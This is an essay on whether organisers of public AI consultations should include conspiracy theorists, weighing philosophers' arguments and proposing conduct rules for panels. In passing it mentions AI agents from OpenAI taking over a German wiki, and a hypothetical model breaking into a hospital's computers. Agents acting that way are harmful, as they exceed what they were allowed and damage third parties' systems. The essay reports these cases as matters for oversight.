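Distrust of AI companies and governments is different from belief in a conspiracy. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, whom few people would call conspiracists, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent.

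In the Annenberg survey, 68 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A person can hold that opinion, and expect Anthropic to cut corners when a rival gets ahead, without believing in a secret plan. A convener that excluded everyone who distrusted the labs or the government would exclude most of the country.

### Telling a warranted suspicion from an unwarranted one

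A suspicion is better founded when there is evidence for the particular claim as well as a motive. Motives are easy to find. For example, OpenAI's critics might want money, and OpenAI might want to silence them. Evidence such as workers' deaths or thousands of messages on a wiki is harder to explain away.

A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of revealing it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that it survives the year is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1 per cent, a secret shared by 20 people has an 82 per cent chance of lasting a year, and one shared by 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. The 1 per cent rate is invented, but the example shows why a few managers could conceal the wiki incident, while a plot involving most of the staff at four rival labs would probably have come out. This estimate is less reliable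 when an organisation tells each person only a small part of the secret, or when the law punishes anyone who talks, as with PRISM, which stayed secret for about six years.

Keeley also suggested looking at how a theory changes when contrary evidence appears. Someone who thinks the labs invented the danger of AI may learn that most academics in the field take it seriously, and reply that the labs pay the academics. Told that Kokotajlo risked $2 million to criticise OpenAI, he may say somebody secretly promised Kokotajlo more. Each reply adds people to the plot and leaves fewer whom the believer could trust to correct him. Someone with a warranted suspicion can usually say what would change his mind.

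None of these signs works well when the company holds the evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is hiding a dangerous ability, and outsiders look for one and find nothing. If they would have found a hidden ability only 20 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 44 per cent. If evaluators with full access would have found it 90 per cent of the time, the same result should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. In the first case, she can reasonably keep suspecting the lab.

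A lab's secrecy doesn't support a conspiracy theory about it, because a lab with nothing discreditable to hide would still protect its model weights and its customers' data. But secrecy also prevents people who believe the company from checking its account. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can say with much confidence why it dismissed three safety researchers without seeing the messages in dispute. Before calling a suspicion unwarranted, a convener should therefore find out whether anyone independent has been able to examine the evidence.

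## The case for including conspiracists

A convener often can't tell whether a suspicion is warranted, but still has to decide whether to invite the person who holds it. In *Responsible innovation in the age of science conspiracism*, Popa and Blok argue that conveners need better reasons for refusing than they usually have, and test four possible reasons. In a companion piece, *Conspiracism as a Litmus Test for Responsible Innovation* (2022), they explain the philosophy behind their answer and use it to criticise the European Commission.

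Both papers are about Covid-19 and 5G, the mobile phone standard that some people blamed for the pandemic, so applying the argument to AI means extending it. People who doubted a Covid-19 vaccine could consult published trials and regulators in many countries, but someone who doubts a lab's account of an unreleased model often has only the lab to ask. Popa and Blok also imagine a scholar sending the invitations, but in AI the host is often a company or government that the guests accuse.

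### An initial claim to take part

Popa and Blok argue that conspiracists generally want what other people want, including truth, safety, justice and freedom. Conspiracists are also sometimes right, as the critics of leaded petrol were. Conspiracists therefore start with a claim to take part, and anyone who wants to exclude them has to show why. Popa and Blok assume that a convener may turn away people who have criminal intentions or attack basic rights, so their argument is about people whom others would exclude mainly because of their theories.

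The appeal to shared values answers the charge that conspiracists have put themselves outside democratic politics. The woman who suspects the labs and the government of hiding what models can do is angry because she thinks officials should tell the truth, and most officials would agree that they should. But a theory and its believer's values aren't always easy to separate. Popa and Blok treat hatred of a group as a separate belief that some conspiracists hold. In *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a supposed Jewish plan to rule the world, the hatred and the theory are the same thing.

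The fact that conspiracists are sometimes right is a weaker reason to include them than it sounds, because people who guess are also sometimes right. Its strength depends on how often they are right and how long it takes to hear them. Suppose that one accusation in 50 against an AI lab is true, and that a panel needs half an hour to hear each. The panel would spend 25 hours on average to find a true one, which is more than half the time the Snohomish County assembly had in total. That might be worthwhile if the true accusations concerned serious failures, but the panel would do better to take accusations in writing and hear only those that came with evidence. The argument is therefore stronger for considering conspiracists' claims than for giving each of them a seat.

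The burden of proof also depends on how the convener chooses participants. In a lottery, everyone whose name is drawn has the same claim to a place, so the convener needs a reason to remove anyone. A convener who invites 40 stakeholders out of thousands turns away nearly everyone without explanation. A conspiracist left off that list has no special complaint unless someone removed her because of her theory.

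Popa and Blok see a difficulty for both sides. A convener who invites people who think the exercise is rigged has to take seriously the possibility that it is, and conspiracists who talk in good faith with the people they accuse have already given up part of their theory. This may be why such invitations are rare. *The limits of inclusion*, by the Dutch researchers Vos, Harambam and Loeber, describes a reluctance to open public dialogues on science to conspiracy theorists, climate sceptics and others. Some scholars defend this reluctance because such guests might spend the time on irrational claims. Others fear that those left out will pursue the conflict by undemocratic or even violent means.

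### Fraud and anonymity

Popa and Blok test a reason for exclusion by inventing a situation in which it gives an uncomfortable answer. They follow Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 story about abortion, in which music lovers kidnap a person and connect her kidneys to a dying violinist for nine months. A story like this can show that a rule is wrong in some imaginable case, but not that the rule is a bad one, since hardly any rule is right in every imaginable case. A speed limit, for example, is still a good idea even though an ambulance should sometimes break it.

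In the story about fraud, an organiser is planning a public discussion of animal welfare. The Society of Animal Lovers has kidnapped everyone who wants a worldwide ban on slaughter and chemically brainwashed them. Its victims can now argue for the ban only with fake videos, fallacies and false information, and they see nothing wrong with doing so. The organiser must either accept the deception or hold the discussion without anyone who supports the ban.

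Popa and Blok find exclusion understandable here, partly because it might deter others, but they don't think fraud alone justifies it, since the group's position may be reasonable even if its methods are not. They also argue that if total brainwashing doesn't disqualify people, a misleading video certainly doesn't. One such video is a 2020 clip in which a man who said he was a telecoms engineer showed a 5G component labelled "COV-19".

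This argument fails because the brainwashed people are not the worst case. Their deception is extreme, but they can't help it, so they are not to blame and no penalty would deter them. Whoever faked the 5G component presumably chose to, and might have reconsidered if it had meant losing a place in the discussion. The story is therefore little help in deciding whether to include people who deceive on purpose.

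In the story, only the deceivers hold the view, which is rarely true. Suppose someone forges a memo in which a lab and a ministry agree to hide a model's abilities. Many people who forged nothing also suspect such an agreement, so the convener can exclude the forger and still hear the suspicion. A ban on slaughter doesn't depend on the fake videos either, since it is a moral position that people can defend in other ways. But if the forged memo is the only evidence of the agreement, the convener has no evidence left after setting it aside.

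Popa and Blok conclude that inclusion applies to arguments and lines of thought, not to individuals as such. This is their reply to the objection that many conspiracy theories have no known author, and that it seems odd to include a stakeholder nobody can find. Popa and Blok imagine a panel on antibiotics in farming. The organiser has invited the last people alive who believe that meat producers and drug companies conspired to spread the use of these drugs, but they all die the night before, of unrelated causes. They think the organiser should still look for what these people wrote and make room for it. They call such material the theory's "discursive capital", and its living supporters its "social capital".

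That conclusion lets a reluctant convener avoid inviting conspiracists. A facilitator could read out the claim that the labs and the government are hiding what models can do, and ask for a response, without inviting the woman who makes the claim. This may be enough for a convener who only wants better decisions, and the facilitator might even put the case better than she would. But if affected people have a right to take part, hearing her argument is no substitute for letting her question witnesses and vote on the recommendations. This difference is hard to see in the story because everyone who could have claimed the right dies.

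Living people who stay anonymous raise another problem, because nobody can question them. This matters when a claim rests on their word. If someone anonymously claims that a lab deleted a test result, the panel needs to know whether that person worked there. But anyone can check a tip about where to find thousands of posts by the lab's agents. Lab employees also have an obvious reason to withhold their names, so a rule against all anonymous evidence would exclude some of the best-informed critics.

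### Screening people at the door

Popa and Blok argue that nobody can settle in advance whose theory is relevant to a discussion, though they think it helps if people put themselves forward. They imagine an organiser who wants to admit only people with relevant theories. The organiser has an infallible lie detector, which reveals what each person believes, and an infallible measure of relevance that everyone accepts. Members of the Society of Animal Lovers, whose theory is about slaughterhouses, ask to join a discussion of 5G and fail the test, because even they see no link between the two. But the people they accuse might also be promoting 5G, and this would emerge only during the discussion.

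The story isn't quite consistent, because an infallible measure would have found the link. It does show that real measures are fallible, but so is every other method of choosing 40 people from thousands. A better objection is that the test treats a person as irrelevant because one of their beliefs is. A man who thinks the moon landings were fake has nothing useful to tell an AI panel about the moon, but he may, like anyone else, lose his job to a model. If he brings up the moon landings, the chair can ask him to return to the subject.

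Critics more often complain that conspiracists won't respond to evidence. Popa and Blok accept that conspiracy theories have an awkward logical form. "Some group of people is conspiring" is only a claim that something exists, and no observation can disprove it, because the group might always be somewhere else. But the same is true of "this model has a dangerous ability that no test has found", and nobody would exclude a safety researcher for suspecting that. Both claims become easier to test when someone adds details, such as which officials met which executives and when.

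Popa and Blok then imagine that the organiser has an infallible detector of responsiveness. They suggest that she might have to take the test herself, because a scholar who would never consider a conspiracist's claim is unresponsive too. They object to the device because people respond in different ways. Someone may refuse to concede anything in public for fear of losing face, and still change later. They see responsiveness as a virtue that depends on circumstances, which makes it a poor entry requirement.

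The paper's most useful idea is to test the organiser as well. A lab that rejects a volunteer for having a closed mind should be able to say what would make it change its own plans. Real screening would be far less accurate than the imaginary device. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers would never reconsider anything, and an interviewer judges each volunteer correctly 80 per cent of the time. The interviewer would turn away 8 of the 10, but also 18 of the other 90, so more than two-thirds of those excluded would have been willing to reconsider.

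Conveners may find it hard to screen people before a discussion, but they needn't tolerate whatever those people do once it starts. A chair can watch whether a participant answers questions, even if this was impossible to predict. Popa and Blok also test each ground for exclusion separately, although two grounds together may justify excluding someone when neither would alone. A convener might admit an anonymous participant, and perhaps even a participant who had once shared a fake video, but refuse an anonymous account that posts forged documents, because nobody would have to answer for the forgery.

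### Monism and pluralism

The companion paper traces disagreements about inclusion to a disagreement about values. A monist, as Popa and Blok use the word, judges a conflict by one overriding good, which in disputes about science is usually truth or reason. A relativist recognises no such standard. Pluralists, among whom Popa and Blok count Isaiah Berlin and Max Weber, think some choices are better than others, but that there are many genuine goods, such as liberty, equality and happiness, and no master value to rank them. They also think all reasonable people share a few basic values, including the protection of life, physical security and some freedom. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire added a rule of fairness, that each party to a conflict must have a chance to state its case.

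A monist might ask whether OpenAI concealed its agents' takeover of the German wiki, find that it did, and declare that the critics had won. A pluralist would also consider that the company had a break-in to deal with and that the public had an interest in knowing what the agents had done. People who disagree completely about OpenAI's motives could still agree on how many days a lab should have to report such an incident.

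Pluralism is less convincing about facts. Popa and Blok want to replace the strict division between true and false with something more gradual. Their example is a figure for a vaccine's effectiveness, which needs qualifying by age group, side effects and so on. But the example shows only that the original statement was imprecise. Either the labs and the government have a secret agreement or they don't, even if nobody outside can be sure. Only how confident people should be is a matter of degree. A panel deciding how far to rely on a lab's own safety tests can't set aside whether the agreement exists and talk about shared values, because the right decision depends on the answer.

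### The Commission's advice on Covid-19

Popa and Blok's example of monism is the European Commission's response to conspiracy theories about the pandemic. They complain that the Commission put truth above every other value, sorted claims into true and false, portrayed conspiracists as morally wrong, and praised tolerance only as an afterthought. They date the policy to 2021, but The Sofia Globe's *EC, Unesco, Twitter and WJC join forces to combat conspiracy theories online* (2020) reported the publication of its infographics in August 2020.

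The text of the infographics supports part of this. The European Commission's *Identifying conspiracy theories* puts the word "evidence" in quotation marks when referring to what conspiracy theorists offer. Its warning signs include an author who "raises questions instead of providing answers" and an author with no tie to a reputable organisation. Someone who applied these tests to leaded petrol in 1950 might well have sided with the industry's researchers. The Commission also insisted that nobody was responsible for creating the virus, while conceding that scientists had not confirmed its animal source. Van Oudheusden and Willems (2026), in *From facts to stage*, observe that experts who played down a laboratory origin too early added to public suspicion.

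Popa and Blok are less fair to the rest of the advice. The Commission said that real conspiracies exist, and cited a 2006 American court ruling that cigarette companies had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking. It told readers to examine their own biases, and to approach believers with questions and empathy instead of ridicule. This is much of what a pluralist would recommend, but Popa and Blok call it vacuous because of the pages that precede it.

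They also misread the European Commission's policy paper *Tackling COVID-19 disinformation* (2020). They quote its call for platforms to curb "coordinated manipulative behaviour" as a description of conspiracists, but the phrase refers to disinformation and influence operations, which use methods such as fake accounts and bots. The Commission distinguished these from people who share false information in good faith, for whom it proposed rebuttals and media literacy. It also stressed free expression. However, its list of responses to dangerous conspiracy theories included possibly removing content and acting against accounts, and a person who lost an account might reasonably feel that the authorities saw her as an enemy.

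None of this advice covered whom to invite to a discussion. During an epidemic, a government can tell people that a rumour is false and still give those who believe it seats on a panel about vaccine policy.

### Opponents instead of enemies

Popa and Blok want conveners to aim for agonism, which is conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to take part. Their examples are boxers in a ring and parties in a parliament. In antagonism, each side sees the other as an enemy to eliminate. Popa and Blok draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks antagonism never disappears entirely. An agonistic discussion of AI could succeed without consensus, as long as the woman who suspects a secret agreement and the official she suspects accepted each other's right to be there.

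This aim affects whom a convener should look for. Some researchers hold that participants should be at an "optimal cognitive distance", different enough to learn from each other but close enough to work together. Popa and Blok reply that this idea comes from research on how well companies and groups perform. They suggest that if the purpose is to widen the range of views, participants should be as different as possible within shared moral limits. That makes sense for a group whose job is to find what others have missed, but less sense for a citizens' assembly, because its members have to agree on recommendations by the last weekend.

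The Dutch project Theatre Dialogues of Dissent has tried agonism, with actors and participants dramatising disputes about climate and nature. Van Oudheusden and Willems describe a workshop at which a farmer asked whether there was a biodiversity crisis at all. Experts answered with facts about declining populations, and the exchange grew heated. The farmers then arranged a group of people to show how they felt. Two pointed at a man in the middle, who looked down, while three others turned their backs. The farmers turned out not necessarily to deny the crisis. They felt blamed for it by a society that rarely set foot in their fields.

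*Contestable Science*, by Vos, Loeber and Harambam, reports on three workshops and three public performances in the same project. No participant reported changing a belief about science because of the other side's arguments, but participants said they had learned about their opponents' views and the experiences behind them. This evidence is self-reported and comes from researchers close to the project. Van Oudheusden and Willems admit that theatre may push facts aside and is hard to do on a large scale. The method also suited the farmers' case because their factual dispute was largely about blame. Someone who says a lab is concealing an incident may mean it literally, and would then want documents more than a better relationship with the lab.

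### Citizens as judges of contested claims

After years of fieldwork among Dutch conspiracy theorists, the sociologist Harambam concluded in *Against modernist illusions* (2021) that academics who study conspiracy theories should not try to debunk them. He argues that social scientists rarely have the expertise to judge claims about vaccines or the collapse of the World Trade Center, so they rely on the authorities that conspiracy theorists distrust. He also thinks that taking sides compromises them as researchers, and that corrections often fail because beliefs depend on identity and trust as well as information. He cites studies in which corrections strengthened the original belief. That effect now looks uncommon, since Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found no sign of it in 2019 when they tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people.

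Harambam would prefer "deliberative citizen knowledge platforms", in which representative groups of ordinary people would assess the quality of public information with help from experts and interested parties. They would look at who produced a claim, by what methods and with what resources. He expects sound science to pass easily. He leaves open how to select and finance the groups. He would have the law deal with theories that incite violence or hatred, and suggests concentrating on the many people who have questions rather than the few who are certain.

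A platform on AI could examine whether OpenAI handled the wiki incident properly. Members could ask when the company knew, whom it told and who paid the experts, but they would struggle to decide whether its logs were complete. A majority vote can't make a claim true, but the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why it can be good evidence. If each of 41 members independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, but if a misleading briefing cuts each member's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong just as often. The result therefore depends heavily on the evidence members see, and a lab would supply much of it.

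The members of Harambam's platforms would also need to agree at their first meeting on what counts as good evidence, which conspiracists often dispute. Dacombe argues in *Just Asking Questions* that theorists of deliberative democracy have not properly dealt with this tension between including everyone and maintaining standards of evidence.

Harambam later helped run a trial that met more practical difficulties. *Democratising science* (van der Stoep, Harambam and Willems, 2025) describes how 114 citizens and 41 professionals in the Netherlands discussed priorities for climate research between November 2023 and May 2024. The organisers had planned to select citizens by a lottery that took account of how close they felt to the world of science. They recruited in the street, hoping that a conversation would overcome distrust better than a letter, and offered €50 for each event. Too few people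 registered to make a lottery worthwhile, so everyone who registered could attend.

The citizens settled their main themes before the scientists joined them, and the scientists took part in small groups instead of giving lectures. The decision-makers who received the results felt that existing research already covered most of the priorities, and took this as confirmation that their work was adequate. Van der Stoep and his colleagues now want such projects to begin with a formal commitment from those who will receive the results. The trial only partly tests Harambam's idea, because it was about priorities, which people who disagree can discuss more easily than disputed facts.

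### When the participants accuse the convener

In Popa and Blok's stories, the organiser is a scholar whom nobody has accused of anything. In frontier AI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have convened many of the consultations. A participant who thinks OpenAI is hiding something may therefore be taking part in a consultation that OpenAI organised.

A convener that has been accused of wrongdoing has a conflict of interest whatever reason it gives for excluding someone. If OpenAI excluded a critic as fraudulent or irrelevant, it might be right, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was just protecting itself. A general rule against conspiracists would also be awkward for OpenAI, because its own lawyer suggested that someone was secretly funding its critics. Someone else should therefore decide who is unfit to take part, even if OpenAI pays for the event.

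Inviting the critic doesn't solve the problem either. Her presence makes the company's process look fairer whatever she says, so she may reasonably refuse, and the company can then say she had her chance. If she does attend, a reassuring result should hardly change her mind, because she would expect the company to arrange one whether or not it had something to hide. Her participation is more useful to everyone if the company gives up control of the process. The table shows one way a lab could divide the work.

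| Task | Risk if the accused lab does it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | It leaves out its accusers | An independent organiser holds a lottery |
| Setting the question | It avoids the accusation | Participants can add questions |
| Choosing witnesses | Its own staff vouch for it | The lab and its critics choose half each |
| Providing evidence | It withholds what is damaging | An outside evaluator checks for omissions |
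| Paying | It threatens to stop | It pays a third party in advance |
| Publishing the result | It delays or edits the report | Participants publish it themselves |

Evidence is the hardest of these to share, because some of it has to stay secret. A lab could make the other changes without giving up much besides control.

Replacing the lab with a government doesn't help someone who suspects both. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, ran the Forum against Fakes with the Interior Ministry, according to mySociety's *Combining online mass consultation with a citizens assembly for effective participation* (2024). The forum collected more than 1,600 proposals on how to deal with disinformation, and a citizens' assembly of 120 people began working on them in March 2024. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly against disinformation* lists age, gender, region, education and migration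 background as the criteria for making the assembly resemble the population, but not trust in government. Even if the ministry behaved impeccably, people who think the state uses the word "disinformation" to discredit its critics had an obvious reason to stay away, and the assembly needed to hear from some of them.

Harambam considers his proposed citizens' platforms realistic only where public institutions are strong, independent and accountable. Where leaders spread conspiracy theories to consolidate their power, he thinks scholars should strengthen democratic institutions instead. The United States doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it has courts and universities that can act independently of the president, but the president has alleged a conspiracy against AI. If the White House convened a panel on the subject, some participants would suspect the White House itself of a conspiracy.

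Before settling anything else, a lab or ministry could ask its accusers which organiser they would accept and what evidence they would want to see. Some might accept a university or a retired judge, though no organiser can satisfy a person who believes each new one is part of the plot. If the accusers name a reasonable candidate and the lab or ministry refuses to hand over the job, other people will have some reason to share their suspicion.

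## The case for setting limits

Even an organiser whom every side accepts may have good reason to turn someone away. The organiser could use a belief test, which excludes people for what they think, or a conduct rule, which excludes or restrains them for actions such as making threats or fabricating evidence. Most of the best-known arguments for exclusion work better as arguments for conduct rules, though they seem at first to support belief tests.

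### Unreasonable citizens

The philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (2005), asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under laws that they all had reason to accept. He calls citizens reasonable if they regard one another as free and equal, offer fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms even when this goes against their own interests, as long as others do too. He considers a doctrine unreasonable if it would replace democracy with dictatorship or the rule of one religion, and he sees no need to argue with it further. Pennanen, in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, points out that Rawls wrote of containing such doctrines "like war and disease" but never said what that would involve.

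By this definition, many conspiracy theorists are reasonable. Someone who suspects the labs and the government of a secret agreement may be wrong about the facts and still want fair terms for everyone. An engineer who knows a lot about AI models but thinks only engineers should have a vote is closer to being unreasonable.

Rawls is also more tolerant than his comparison with disease suggests. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) thinks an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others are intolerant of it, but that they should restrict its freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. In the later book, he adds that the same principles of justice apply to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines, and that the limit depends on what conduct those principles permit.

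Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who builds on Rawls, would allow the state to act earlier. As Pennanen explains, Quong thinks reasonable citizens accept three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. He counts citizens as unreasonable if they reject any of these ideas or don't give them priority over their other aims. Unreasonable citizens would keep the general rights and benefits of citizenship, but they would have no part in deciding what those rights are, and the rights wouldn't protect them when they pursue unreasonable aims.

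In 3:16 AM's *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong gives the example of a march by neo-Nazis who claim that other citizens lack equal standing. He thinks they have no more right to protection than someone who steals because he considers the owner's interests irrelevant. Parents who want an illiberal religious education for their children are a harder case, because some of their interests are reasonable and the state has to weigh these against the danger.

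For a panel, this argument supports ignoring certain proposals. Suppose a participant wants the panel to recommend that immigrants have no say in AI policy. The others needn't seek a compromise with him on that, though he may still have something useful to say about security. Quong writes that public reason excludes unreasonable views and claims, not the citizens who hold them.

Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, agrees that the state may forbid unreasonable conduct, but only because the conduct violates other people's rights. A convener can apply this version more easily because it only has to find out what someone did. Pennanen also reports the philosopher Anthony Laden's worry that the more powerful party often decides which views count as unreasonable or as mere whining. This is a serious problem in frontier AI, where a lab that applied Quong's three ideas to its own critics could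 easily mistake an inconvenient demand for an unfair one.

### How conspiracy theories spread

The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule were more concerned with the harm that conspiracy theories do. Their paper *Conspiracy Theories* (2009) covers only theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. They argue that most believers are neither mad nor irrational. Believers suffer from what they call a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they have few sources of information and those sources are poor.

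They explain how a theory spreads partly by an informational cascade. In their example, Andrews says that a conspiracy caused some deaths. Barnes has doubts, but she trusts him as much as herself, so she tosses a coin and agrees. Charleton has some evidence against the theory, but he reasons that two people probably know more than he does, so he agrees too. Everyone who speaks after him is in the same position.

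Suppose each person's own evidence points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The first two speakers will both give the wrong answer 28 per cent of the time, and everyone else will then follow them. This happens when both have misleading evidence (0.4 × 0.4), or when only the first does and the second agrees after a coin toss (0.4 × 0.6 × ½). If the first two disagree, which happens 24 per cent of the time, their opinions cancel out and the third speaker starts afresh. Overall, the group settles on the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time (0.28 ÷ 0.76). Condorcet's 41 independent voters, with equally reliable evidence, would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time.

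Sunstein and Vermeule add that people hide their doubts so their friends won't think less of them, that like-minded groups become more extreme as they talk, and that doubters tend to leave. *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts* calls this explanation of why conspiracy theories are popular implausible. If the explanation is right, a convener has good reason to draw a panel from more than one group and to have members write down their opinions before anyone speaks. But it is a poor reason to exclude conspiracists, because it predicts that people who can talk only to each other will become more extreme.

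Sunstein and Vermeule also warn that a government may make a theory look plausible by rebutting it, since people infer that officials are worried. A seat on a panel could have the same effect. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest rebutting more theories, so that no single rebuttal stands out. A panel that takes accusations in writing could do something similar by publishing a short reply to each.

### Covert government engagement

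Sunstein and Vermeule list five things a government might do about conspiracy theories: ban them, tax the people who spread them, argue against them, hire credible private parties to do so, or informally encourage such parties to help. Their main proposal, "cognitive infiltration", combines the last three. Officials or their allies would enter the groups that produce the theories and raise doubts. Some would do this openly, as State Department officials had already done on radical Islamist websites, and others anonymously or under false identities. Sunstein and Vermeule admit that exposure could entrench the theory, but note that it might also make members distrust each other, which they would welcome if it made conspiratorial groups harder to organise.

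Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, replies that under this plan officials would secretly deceive people to persuade them that officials don't secretly deceive people. If the targets found out, they would believe one more conspiracy theory, and it would be true. Sunstein and Vermeule should expect the targets to find out, since they argue in the same article that open societies rarely keep government secrets for long. Coady adds that the plan appears to break American laws against covert propaganda.

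He also recalls COINTELPRO, a secret FBI programme that infiltrated and discredited the civil rights movement, opponents of the Vietnam War and others. It came to light because activists burgled an FBI office and stole the documents. Sunstein and Vermeule say they don't want infiltration of this kind, with its surveillance and prosecutions, but people who don't know an official is present can't check why he is there. In a 2014 book, Sunstein presented infiltration as only one of several possible responses.

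Coady's objections seem decisive against undercover officials. Using such officials in a consultation on AI would also confirm the suspicion that the government had rigged the consultation. But his objections hardly apply to officials who give their names, such as a government scientist answering questions at a citizens' assembly.

### Propaganda, seats and time

Quassim Cassam thinks conspiracy theories serve mainly as political propaganda, whether or not the people who repeat them intend this or even believe what they say. If he is right, there is another reason for caution, because a panel that checks such a theory gives propaganda an audience even if the experts refute every claim. He recommends pointing out the politics behind a theory as well as rebutting it.

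This is a good reason not to let a promoter use a televised hearing for publicity, but a weaker reason to exclude an ordinary believer from a private panel, because she may have no political aim. Other claims also have political functions, including a lab's announcement that its model is safe and President Trump's claim that there is a conspiracy against AI.

The practical argument for exclusion is that seats and time are scarce. Suppose 40 people have 20 hours of discussion, or half an hour each. Someone who spends a quarter of every hour arguing that the organisers have rigged the process will use five hours, which is ten people's share. A few people can also block a panel's recommendations by voting against them. The Snohomish County assembly had 29 voters and an 80 per cent threshold, so six members who rejected the whole exercise could have defeated every recommendation, compared with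 15 under simple majority rule.

Any convener has to plan for members who disrupt meetings by objecting to the process, however rare they turn out to be. But such objections can be correct, as when civil society groups complained that they never received the minutes they had been promised in the negotiations on the European code of practice. A convener could set aside the first hour of a 20-hour process for these objections, answer them in writing, and return to them only if someone brings new evidence. This would protect the other 19 hours without requiring anyone to trust the organisers. If a member keeps interrupting after that, the chair can remove them for interrupting, whatever their opinion of the process.

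### Four possible limits

A convener can set limits on beliefs, on affiliation, on conduct during the process, or on conduct outside it. Two hypothetical cases help test these options. Ana works at a lab, believes its managers are hiding a dangerous test result, and has given a regulator a copy. Ben believes no conspiracy theory, but he posts AI engineers' home addresses online and urges people to go to their homes and frighten them. A good rule would admit Ana and exclude Ben.

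| Limit | Ana, a whistleblower | Ben, who organises harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: no conspiracists | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly admitted |
| Affiliation: nobody from labs or protest groups | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly admitted if he belongs to neither |
| Conduct during the process: no threats or fabricated evidence | Admitted | Wrongly admitted if he behaves well there |
| Conduct outside it, broad version: no breach of any law or contract | Probably excluded, wrongly | Excluded |
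| Conduct outside it, narrow version: no threats, violence or intimidation | Admitted | Excluded |

The belief test gives the wrong result for both people. Ana's suspicion is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense of the term, but it is also why the panel needs to hear from her.

Affiliation is easier to check than belief and gives members some idea of a person's interests, but it is a poor guide to what that person will do. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the device was in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). OpenAI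 fired the man and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

These are allegations, and the complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings. If they are true, a rule that admitted people because they worked at the lab would have admitted him. The attorney general stressed that he was a Saudi national, but a rule against Saudis would exclude millions of innocent people and wouldn't stop people of other nationalities from making recordings. It makes more sense to have participants declare their employers and funders, so that other members can take these into account.

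Rules on conduct during the process are the fairest, because everyone can know them in advance and see whether someone has broken them. But they work only after the fact, and only against conduct the chair can see. Ben could be charming all weekend while his followers called the other members at night. A convener could also define "disruption" so loosely that it covered persistent questions. The rules should therefore name particular acts, and someone other than the convener should hear appeals.

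A limit on outside conduct is necessary to deal with Ben, but it has to be narrow. Ana has probably broken a confidentiality agreement, and the activists who exposed COINTELPRO committed burglary. But neither Ana nor the activists made other participants afraid to speak, which is what a panel most needs to prevent. Rawls's standard is useful here too, because a convener should have good evidence of danger before it acts. If someone faces a serious accusation but there is no verdict, the convener can ask them to take part by video until the facts are clearer.

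### Threats and violence

AI companies have reason to worry about their employees' safety. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it had expelled him. On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's San Francisco home with a firebomb. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were trying to identify a woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a July hearing where a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health. He had not yet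 stood trial.

Some people will want to exclude a whole movement after an attack by someone who shares its views. Sunstein and Vermeule give an argument for this. Many people shared the beliefs about the federal government that inspired the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and it took only a few of them to carry it out. Sunstein and Vermeule conclude that violence becomes nearly inevitable as the number of believers grows.

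As more people come to hold a belief, an attack by one of them may become more likely, but the risk from any one believer on a panel can still be tiny. Suppose each believer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing a violent act in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39 per cent among 50,000 believers and over 99 per cent among 500,000. The police should therefore expect an attack from the larger group, but the chance that a particular believer will be violent is still 1 in 100,000. Checking bags at the door would do more for everyone's safety than excluding believers from the panel.

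The same reasoning applies to the companies. Nobody would bar all of OpenAI's employees from AI policy because one of them may have bugged a conference room. An organisation becomes responsible for someone's misconduct when its leaders order, fund, praise or conceal it. If a campaign group's director posted engineers' addresses and the group defended him, a convener could refuse the group a place. Even then, a member of the group who was chosen by lottery should keep her seat unless she took part in the harassment.

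A convener can ask every organisation to accept a ban on threats as a condition of taking part. It shouldn't ask only the labs' critics to condemn the firebombing, because that would treat them as suspects because of their opinions.

### Companies and officials who mislead

A company can do more damage to a panel by misleading it than most hecklers could by disrupting it. Suppose a company tells members that its model failed to break into a hospital's computers in one test, but leaves out a second test in which it succeeded. The discussion may be polite, but the members will vote on a false account of the risk. A convener that would exclude a campaigner for forging a memo shouldn't overlook the company's omission.

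But excluding the lab altogether might suit it, because it would no longer have to answer questions. A better penalty is to take away any vote and any part in choosing witnesses or checking the briefing, while still calling its staff to give evidence. A panel without legal powers can't force them to come, but it can publish their refusal. Other labs should keep their places, just as a peaceful campaigner should keep hers after someone else's attack.

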